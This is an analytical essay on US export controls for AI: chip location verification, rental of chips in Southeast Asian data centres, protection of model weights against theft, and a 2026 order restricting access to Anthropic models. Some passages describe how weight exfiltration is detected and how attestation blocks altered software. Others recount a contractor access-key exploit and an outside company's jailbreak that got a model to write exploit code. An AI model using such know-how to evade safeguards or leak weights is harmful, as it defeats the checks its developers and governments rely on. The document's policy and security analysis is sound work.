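Congress may turn this company policy into law through the Chip Security Act. The version introduced in May 2025, reproduced on congress.wiki, would have directed the Commerce Department to require location verification on controlled chips within 180 days. The looser text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026 allows a year and calls for a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a product has reached a forbidden destination. Delay checks, periodic audits at the buyer's site, and certificates from American-headquartered companies that keep control of the chips would all qualify. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) already included these options by July 2025.

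The department could therefore comply with the act by ordering more of the audits that replicas allegedly defeated. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner could prepare for each visit. The point is sound, though the department could choose random visits or location checks based on signal delay when it writes the rules. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would increase government spending by $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That would not pay for many inspectors, so companies would have to do most of the work.

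As of 6 December 2026 the act was not law. Its supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, endorsed the plan on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The final text was due within days.

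### Objections from the industry and from Beijing

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in saying this, but Nvidia decided two weeks later to require its own tracking software, which makes "infeasible" hard to defend. The objection that the requirements are untested is stronger, because a system that works for willing customers may fail against a smuggler. Perlo's *Bill that would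 mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (2026) reports that firms that track shipments of sensitive technology support the bill, though they could also profit from it.

China's objection is that the chips may contain backdoors, which are hidden means of access or control. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American experts considered remote shutdown technology mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. When the location software became public that December, Nvidia said the software could not disable a chip.

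The narrow check described above supports Nvidia's position, because signing a random number reveals nothing about the owner's data and cannot switch anything off. Nvidia also promised to publish the source code of the program that customers install, so they can see what it sends. The regulator's worry still has some basis. Nvidia's product collects more than location, and figures on how heavily a data centre uses its chips reveal something about its owner's work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* also discusses chips that would restrict their own operation in a controlled territory, which is close to the remote shutdown that Beijing fears. A foreign owner cannot easily verify that a manufacturer under American law will never add such a function in a later firmware update.

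### Control inside another state's territory

Location checks do not fit neatly under interdependence sovereignty, because a chip responding from a data centre in Johor is not crossing a border. They resemble the control component of domestic sovereignty, except that the territory is Malaysia's. An American inspector in Johor normally needs the Malaysian government's consent, so a visit leaves Malaysia's Westphalian sovereignty formally intact. A landmark server can check a chip's location over a network connection without that consent.

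Phones, cars and tractors routinely report to foreign manufacturers, and a company that installs Nvidia's software has accepted a condition of sale, so not every such connection is an intrusion. But if American law requires the report and American officials can punish the owner for a wrong answer, as they could under a strict version of the Chip Security Act, the United States is exercising authority inside Malaysia with a means of control it previously lacked. Malaysia still has the authority to forbid the software, but it might then lose access to the chips.

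Farrell and Newman's idea of a hub helps explain the change. Power over TSMC does not extend to chips already sold, but regular replies to a landmark server would let the manufacturer keep track of them, much as SWIFT can track payments. If the checks become widespread and resist tampering, they would be evidence against the prediction that legal claims grow faster than the means of enforcing them, because a small network of servers could check more chips than BIS's inspectors ever will.

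China can limit this monitoring. The committee's text covers every controlled chip sent to a foreign country, which would include the H200s that Washington licenses for sale to Chinese companies. Beijing already discouraged purchases of the H20, and in July 2026 it denounced the Chip Security Act and two related measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If China bars chips that report their location, it will be using its own interdependence sovereignty, and the United States will be unable to monitor a trade it chose to permit.

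## Controlling the remote use of chips abroad

A location check does not detect a company in Shenzhen using a chip over the internet if the chip is in Johor, where its owner registered it. Chinese AI developers used chips abroad this way for years. American rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, but companies in Southeast Asia could buy them legally and rent them to whoever paid.

### Renting instead of smuggling

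A customer can sign a contract with a data-centre operator, log in remotely, upload its training data, train a model and download the weights without moving any chips. The data can also be carried by hand. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with about 80 terabytes of data on hard drives in their suitcases. They planned to train a model on some 300 rented servers and take it home, and a customs officer searching their suitcases would have found nothing to seize.

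The practice is almost as old as the chip controls. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions that iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, rented A100s through third parties. *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres by late 2025. It also cites Reuters as reporting that DayOne, a Singaporean operator, earned 69 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, probably ByteDance.

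The estimate of how much computing power China obtained in 2024 also leaves out rented chips, because it counted only chips inside the country. The missing amount is probably large. Tencent alone had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, a little over $4 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). At about $40,000 per B200, including a share of the server, that would buy roughly 100,000 chips. Their combined processing power would be about two-thirds of the estimated total for all of China in 2024. Counting rented chips therefore makes it harder to defend the prediction that forbidden buyers get less than half of what they would buy freely.

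Krasner's definition of interdependence sovereignty covers information, so a model trained in Malaysia and sent to Shenzhen is a cross-border flow in his sense. But it crosses the borders of Malaysia and China, and neither government was trying to stop it. The US government objected to a service that one foreign company sold to another.

### Why renting was not an export

The EAR cover goods, software and technology, and BIS long treated computing power, a service, as outside the regulations. The agency set out this view in advisory opinions, which are letters explaining how the rules apply to a particular case. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, dates the position to January 2009, when BIS concluded that the regulations did not cover computing capacity provided through a grid or cloud. In a 2011 opinion, BIS concluded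 that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for its foreign network administrators merely because customers stored controlled technology on its machines.

BIS reaffirmed the 2009 position in 2014. It similarly took the view that foreigners' remote use of software on American servers was not an export, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

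This made sense for ordinary software. Someone who runs an engineering program on a distant server gets the answer to one problem, and the provider keeps the program. It suits AI training badly because the customer leaves with a model that may have taken thousands of chips to produce, and can keep using it without renting those chips again.

BIS could already act against some customers under other rules, which restrict help with weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. In May 2025 the agency warned that renting out chips for AI training could fall under these rules. But they depend on what the provider knows about the customer's purpose, and a customer can lie about that. A chip licensing rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 required buyers in China to vet their own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users. Nvidia resisted a similar condition on a proposed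 sale of H200s to ByteDance and had not accepted the government's draft by early February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026).

Some Chinese companies may have bought chips abroad outright through foreign subsidiaries. GMA Network reported that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had been buying this way "very likely at scale". At the end of May 2026 BIS issued guidance on such purchases, and its spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the licence requirement had existed since 2023. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using the chips.

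On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would address remote use directly. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items subject to the EAR. The Senate version has sponsors from both parties, listed in Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but the bill was still pending in early December.

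### Section 744.24

Without waiting for the Act, BIS added section 744.24 to the regulations in its rule of 19 November 2026, which also introduced the licences for chip shipments to five countries. The section applies the licence requirement to the chip and leaves the computing service itself unregulated. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company from Macau or from a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. Officials decide applications case by case.

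A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters, or that of its ultimate parent, is in China. The place of incorporation does not matter, so Alibaba counts as Chinese even though its parent company is legally a Cayman Islands company. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, and an exporter who deliberately avoids finding out can also count as knowing.

The section also covers chips already abroad. The regulations define a transfer within a foreign country as a change in an item's end use or end user there. A Malaysian operator that bought chips for local customers and later rents them to ByteDance may therefore have made a transfer, even though the chips have not moved. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current holder took no part in the original purchase. The rule also removes the usual allowance for foreign products with a small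 share of American content.

Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old position on cloud services but does not fully overturn it. Section 744.24 does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because its licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would matter most in such cases. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the Act as a way to bring some foreign use of computers in the United States under export control law.

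BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose videos or products for each user, because it considered them less of a threat. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) adds that the customer must use the computing power only for this purpose and that reporting duties apply. The same chips could also train a language model, so an operator relying on the exception needs to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

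Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that do not obtain one may "face future export restrictions", which would limit their supply of new chips but leave the chips they already have working. This threat should persuade an operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation, but it matters less to one that intends to run its present chips until they wear out. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, which matters to operators that relied on the advisory opinions.

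### Counting the threshold in chips

A "significant" amount of computing power means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. One H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so an operator needs a licence once it rents out 758 of them (12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = 757.6).

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
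| H100 (2022) | 15,840 | 758 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rubin (2026) | about 140,000 | 86 |

The Rubin figure of 140,000 is Nvidia's advertised training speed of 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, multiplied by 4, the number of bits. One rack of 72 Rubin processors would fall just under the threshold, and two racks would be well over it. Better chips do not loosen the control, because the threshold limits total computing power rather than the number of chips.

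The limit severely restricts training of the largest models. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It restricts smaller models much less. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million hours of H800 time. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so 757 H100s could repeat that run in about five months. They could also run a very large trained model for many users, since their combined memory of about 60 terabytes would hold thirty copies of a 2-terabyte model.

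Operators must apply the threshold to each data centre or group of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes linked centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This prevents a company from splitting a large cluster between two neighbouring buildings and counting each separately. It is less effective against a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators. The customer might join them into one cluster, though training across distant sites is slower and more complicated. No single operator would see more than a fifth of that cluster. The firm suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding sites together before the deadline of 19 January 2027.

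### Operators as enforcers

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly and to trace whether anyone from the covered countries owns or controls them, even through intermediaries. For example, a Malaysian operator must now find out who owns or controls a Singaporean company that wants to rent 500 servers. Company registers help only where they show the real owners, and some offshore registers do not. The customer may also be a reseller that rents capacity in bulk and sells it in small pieces to people the operator never meets.

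Companies can also move their headquarters. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its base from China to Singapore in 2025. If a company moves its executives but leaves many of its engineers in Beijing, the operator renting it chips has to decide which city is the headquarters, and may not decide impartially when a large contract depends on the answer.

Operators have better means of control than chip sellers. They hold the contracts and payment records, can see which accounts log in and from where, and can disconnect a customer the same day. But their incentives are much worse, because an operator like DayOne could lose most of its revenue by acting on what it found.

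Outsiders would see few signs that chips abroad were being used remotely. A cluster of 758 H100s fills 95 servers, which draw about one megawatt before cooling. Malaysia has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*), so neither satellite images nor electricity bills would identify a cluster of that size. Nvidia's monitoring software would show an inspector that a chip was in the right building and in use, but not which company was renting it.

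Evidence of evasion will therefore have to come from bank transfers, invoices, login records, former employees, or a Chinese developer that publishes revealing details about its training run. The operator holds some of these records, and BIS can demand them, but local privacy or secrecy laws may limit what an operator abroad can hand over.

A blacklist is much easier for operators to follow. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on the Entity List, and Mustaffa reports that Malaysia's trade ministry arranged for data-centre operators to be told not to serve them. Each operator then had seven names to check. Section 744.24 covers companies that nobody has named, and some operators may respond by refusing anyone with Chinese investors, because refusing takes less work than investigating. Mistaken refusals are unlikely to come to light, since a company turned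 away in Johor has little reason to complain to Washington.

Banks have become a further check. A company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese clients recently asked to extend its loans, but its lenders delayed, citing due diligence, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Even lenders unconcerned with American security have reason to ask who the tenants are, because they want to know whether the rent will still be paid after February.

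### The first weeks

Reaction in Washington was favourable, though the way the rule came about raised questions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). That is true of the newest chips, but the government had been licensing sales of the H200 for most of the year.

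The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must enforce the rule on remote access but apparently had limited influence over its design. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Days earlier, the Treasury secretary had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

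Nvidia had long opposed wider controls on foreign data centres, according to a report by *The Information* that 황 summarises. The report described the rule as a possible sign that Nvidia was losing influence in Washington. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November, four days before the rule became public.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures without naming any. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting money. Moonshot warned that losing foreign computing power could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Z.AI, another developer, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model.

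These accounts call for some caution. Existing services could lawfully continue until February, so a general cut-off cannot explain a delay in November, and developers that are late for other reasons could blame the restrictions. Suppliers did act early, however. An industry insider told Yicai that Nvidia had informed partners such as Dell of a temporary halt to server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Chinese companies also cannot easily make up the shortfall at home, because domestic factories cannot keep up with demand. A Shanghai-based former project manager told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen", but this is one person's guess.

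The prediction that control moves from the border to firms was about model weights and hosted models, so rented chips test it only indirectly. The comparison is close, though, because companies that rent out chips, like those that host models, sell access and keep custody. The prediction has held up well for rented chips. Washington did not try to filter traffic between Shenzhen and Johor, and left enforcement to chip sellers and data-centre operators. Most of the early effects came from decisions by companies and banks, before any official had visited a site or refused a licence under the new section.

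Physical controls still matter, because foreign operators have a reason to obey mainly if they need more American-designed chips. Firms that are given enforcement duties may also fail to carry them out. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have not decided how much spending to move, and are waiting to see how aggressively Washington enforces the rule. Rental prices may provide the earliest evidence of whether operators are complying. If operators are refusing Chinese customers after 17 February, those customers should have to pay noticeably more than others for an hour on the same chip.

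## Keeping unpublished weights inside the company that holds them

A company that rents out chips can disconnect a customer, but it cannot cut off access to a copy of its weights that has left its control. Customs officers can do little to prevent the loss. They never see a file sent over a network, and if they inspected a drive carried abroad, they would find encrypted data, like that on most business laptops. Filtering internet traffic at the border would not help much more, because developers routinely send weights between their own data centres, and one large encrypted transfer looks like another from outside.

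The company that stores unpublished weights is responsible for protecting them. A government can influence the company through rules, help and the threat of punishment. In Krasner's scheme, this power is part of domestic sovereignty.

### Guarding a file that machines must read

A company cannot lock its weights away, because every machine that answers customers' questions has to read them. It can limit the number of copies, but serving customers requires more of them. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in use, notes that training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters. Serving spreads the same weights over rented processors, shared data centres and distant sites. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though the speaker expected companies to confine them to data centres.

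Companies also limit who can reach each copy. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten measures, most of which restrict access. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights. Only company-authorised devices can log in to the systems that hold the weights, and the most powerful accounts must log in again every hour. Sensitive systems also block commands from unapproved networks, so a stolen password is of little use outside the approved ones.

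Another item on the list is a cap on how much data can leave. Caps suit language models because their answers are tiny compared with their weights. Suppose a data centre produces 200,000 words or word fragments a second, at about four bytes each, or 0.8 megabytes a second in total. If outgoing data were capped at that rate, a 2-terabyte file of weights that could otherwise leave in hours would take 29 days, even if no customer received an answer in the meantime.

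The company can tighten the limit by checking the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that a trusted machine recompute answers and flag any that the model would have been very unlikely to give, which leaves little room to hide weights in the outgoing traffic. In a test on an open model with 30 billion weights, the check slowed covert copying more than two hundredfold.

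Encryption protects a file on a disk, but a processor has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Some newer chips can refuse to decrypt them for unapproved software. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the code it will run and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware. A separate server compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions and releases the decryption key only if they match. An administrator who altered the software to copy the weights out would change the fingerprint and get no decryption key. As with location checks, the method fails if someone extracts the signing key from the chip. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends stronger hardware designed for weights, because some national security settings need more protection than today's protected processors offer.

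None of this fully protects against an employee whose job is to handle the weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies are recruiting former intelligence officers, including, at OpenAI, from the CIA. Private employers can check references and criminal records, but only the government can grant a security clearance or search intelligence files. American employment law also limits how far a company can prefer citizens when it hires.

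### RAND's five security levels

How much protection weights need depends on the attacker. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5) in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Each level corresponds to a stronger type of attacker than the level below it.

| Level | Attackers the defences should probably stop | Resources assumed for one operation |
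|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically with moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
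| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The definitions are weaker than the table may suggest. A system at SL4 will "likely" stop "most" attacks of that type, and SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system does so. An operation costing $10 million could also yield a file that cost hundreds of millions to produce, so a state agency that expected to succeed would have good reason to try.

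A defender has to cover many routes at once. The RAND team identified 38 distinct ways an attacker might reach the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm that one of the RAND authors runs. If a company had an independent 95 per cent chance of blocking each route, its chance of blocking all 38 would be 0.95<sup>38</sup>, or about 14 per cent. With two independent barriers of that quality on every route, the chance would rise to about 91 per cent. Real attackers do not try every route and real barriers often share weaknesses, but the calculation shows why security engineers put so much effort into overlapping defences.

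### Where the laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the story, in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. That would mean neither could reliably keep out a capable foreign government. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable because outsiders may miss defences that a company keeps secret, though they may also miss weaknesses.

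Anthropic's own documents support the main finding. Since May 2025 the company has applied a standard called ASL-3 to its more capable models. ASL-3 is meant to stop most criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but it excludes state programmes that target the company and what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders. These include anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. RAND's similarly named SL3 is meant to stop insiders too, so a company could satisfy ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

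The company added in its August 2026 risk report that no frontier developer could yet stop the attackers it excludes. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company expects the problem to get harder because new computing capacity comes from providers with uneven security and better models help attackers sooner than defenders. Another reason is that stricter checks on customers and defences against distillation (training one model on another's answers) make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. A government that restricts access to hosted models should therefore expect more attempts at theft. The blogger also notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of its ten security measures without identifying the six. This secrecy may help security, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the measures are as strong as they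 look.

Google DeepMind tied its framework to RAND's scale more directly. The February 2025 version recommended security comparable to SL2 for models that could seriously help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These were recommendations for future models, and the document did not establish which level Google had reached. Some other developers have made no public commitment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts.

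Companies can also rewrite their commitments. Anthropic (2026) describes its framework as voluntary, and the version of 8 July 2026 was the third to take effect in ten weeks. Earlier versions listed required security controls, which the company dropped because it found them too rigid. A customer or regulator could check a fixed list more easily than a goal such as protection against "most attackers", although a fixed list becomes outdated.

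### Known losses

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although attackers had broken into other systems at AI companies, including Microsoft's email. However, people who held weights lawfully have leaked them. In March 2023 someone posted online the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had given only to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models. Both leaks were hard to prevent because the developers had already shared the weights outside the company.

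A case at Anthropic in April 2026 shows why custody of weights matters. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes and found that nobody had taken weights. Because the contractors could use the models only through the company's machines, closing the route ended their access. It would not have done so if they had copied the weights.

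Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outsider, which is also worrying. A thief who copies weights has good reason to stay quiet, so the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. It is better evidence that nobody has stolen and published a leading model, since other developers would probably have recognised it.

### A lost file and a lost crate

Stolen model weights are harder to contain than stolen chips. A stolen server of eight H100s can do only a limited amount of work each day and will be obsolete in four or five years, and police can restore the control by recovering it. Someone who steals the weights of a leading model can give perfect copies to ten laboratories at almost no cost, and police who found one copy could not know whether others existed. The thief can also remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with dangerous requests, a risk that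 *AI Security Priorities* emphasises.

The difference affects how a government should spend its money. Extra chip inspectors are worth paying for even if some illegal shipments get through, but nearly all the value of protecting weights comes from preventing or delaying the first loss.

Delaying the theft of a model is valuable because models age. The January 2025 rule exempted weaker closed models, and by the same reasoning a stolen model stops giving the thief an advantage once the best open model overtakes it. If that takes a year, a defence that delays the theft by nine months denies the thief most of the advantage. Ageing matters less for some dangers, because a model that can help to make a weapon will still be able to do so after better models appear.

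A stolen model still needs chips, but a few trays of processors can run one copy for an intelligence agency's analysts. Serving a hundred million people 1,000 words or word fragments each per day would take about 1,160 processors working constantly, or some sixteen of Nvidia's 72-processor racks, if each processor produced 1,000 a second. That is a small fraction of the chips China obtained in 2024, so a chip shortage would not prevent even this. A shortage would be a greater obstacle for someone who wanted to keep thousands of AI agents working around the clock or to train a successor. NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that studied open models, adds that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A government with authority over those data centres could order them to stop running the model.

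Even if a company protected its weights perfectly, a determined state could still try to steal its know-how, which may be worth more in the long run because it helps to build the next model. Know-how is also harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a company can isolate its weights as a single file, but that research ideas are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some can be passed on in a short conversation.

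### What the state can require

Governments had required little of this by December 2026. The EU went furthest, with an AI Act that obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A voluntary code of practice explains how, and asks companies to state which attackers they defend against, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. These attackers are roughly those of SL3, so a company could follow the code without preparing for a foreign intelligence service. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework based on the code.

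California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, took a lighter approach. It required large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer, and to report a theft to the state only if it resulted in death or injury. Developers would usually not have to report a quiet theft by a foreign agency, although that is the kind export control officials most need to know about.

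Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the government should require the laboratories to do more. But nobody has yet shown what SL5 looks like in a working AI company. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers a first draft of requirements for AI data centres, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed a national programme to reach SL5. A state can provide things that companies cannot buy, including intelligence warnings and security clearances for staff. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that coordinated effort could bring some improvements fairly quickly, but that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

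Criminal law works best against insiders, whom the police can arrest. The threat of prison does little to deter a hacker who works for a foreign government and stays in that country. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and computing systems. Each espionage count carries up to fifteen years in prison.

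All of these measures aim to stop a file from crossing a border, but few of them operate there. A rule that two employees must approve each request protects the weights equally against foreign spies and domestic criminals. In Krasner's terms, the state is using domestic sovereignty to control what leaves its territory, a kind of control he classifies as interdependence sovereignty. A government that took the phrase "border control" literally might fund customs instead of security inside the company. Theft by a foreign agency also does not fit his account of Westphalian sovereignty very well, because a spy breaks the victim state's laws without claiming any authority inside it.

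The prediction that control would move from the border to firms looks right so far, but mainly because no other arrangement was available. A harder test would be to check whether firms under strict security duties lose weights less often than others, but nobody can do that while the duties are light and no thefts are known.

Domestic sovereignty also ends at the border, and model weights may be stored beyond it. An American developer that serves customers from a data centre abroad keeps a copy where American police cannot enter without permission, and the host government can change its own laws on access to the building. The key to the encrypted weights matters more than the building, and American export rules largely depend on that key. A developer that keeps the key on a server in the United States can refuse to release it if the host government seizes the machines.

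## Controlling who may use a hosted model

A developer that keeps its weights secure still has to decide who may use the model. With a hosted model, this decision should be much easier to enforce than a ban on chips or copied weights, because the developer can turn any user away. On 12 June 2026 the United States used export controls for the first time to restrict access to an AI model. The order kept foreign users out within hours, but Americans lost access too.

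### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, which refused many requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic by letter to obtain an individual licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints Bloomberg's report. The requirement covered everyone outside the United States and every foreign person inside it, including Anthropic's own staff. American export law does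 not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so Anthropic needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer in San Francisco use Fable if she was on a work visa, but not if she had a green card.

The letter did not explain the danger. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or got round its safeguards. The official added that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. The other company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that the technique made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon".

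Anthropic gave a much milder account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It said Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave that last task to eight other models, including one of its own smallest and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all eight completed it. If that is right, a foreign hacker who lost access to Fable could still get from other models what this technique provided. But Anthropic was judging evidence against its own product, and officials may have worried about what else the technique could unlock.

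Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed such evaluations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This seems inconsistent with Kessler's answer, unless the researchers reached that view only after the letter.

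Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could not comply with the order as written and shut off both models for everyone. A provider can see roughly where a connection comes from, but this does not show the user's nationality. Perhaps 4 or 5 per cent of people living in the United States are foreign persons in the legal sense, and identifying them would have meant collecting identity or immigration papers from every user. Anthropic also had a legal reason to prefer a complete shutdown, because serving even one foreign person by mistake could be an offence, while refusing service to Americans was not. An order limited to users abroad would have been much easier to follow, since Anthropic already refused service in some countries, including China.

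On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos only. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic could now serve the organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and could restore access for its own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The new terms were practical for a product with few partners, because Anthropic only had to check organisations against a short list and could leave each one responsible for its own employees. They would not have worked for Fable, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

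The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also stopped more harmless coding requests than before. The company also promised government testers earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. DW cites a letter in which Lutnick tied the withdrawal to Anthropic's agreement to find and fix security problems on its own initiative.

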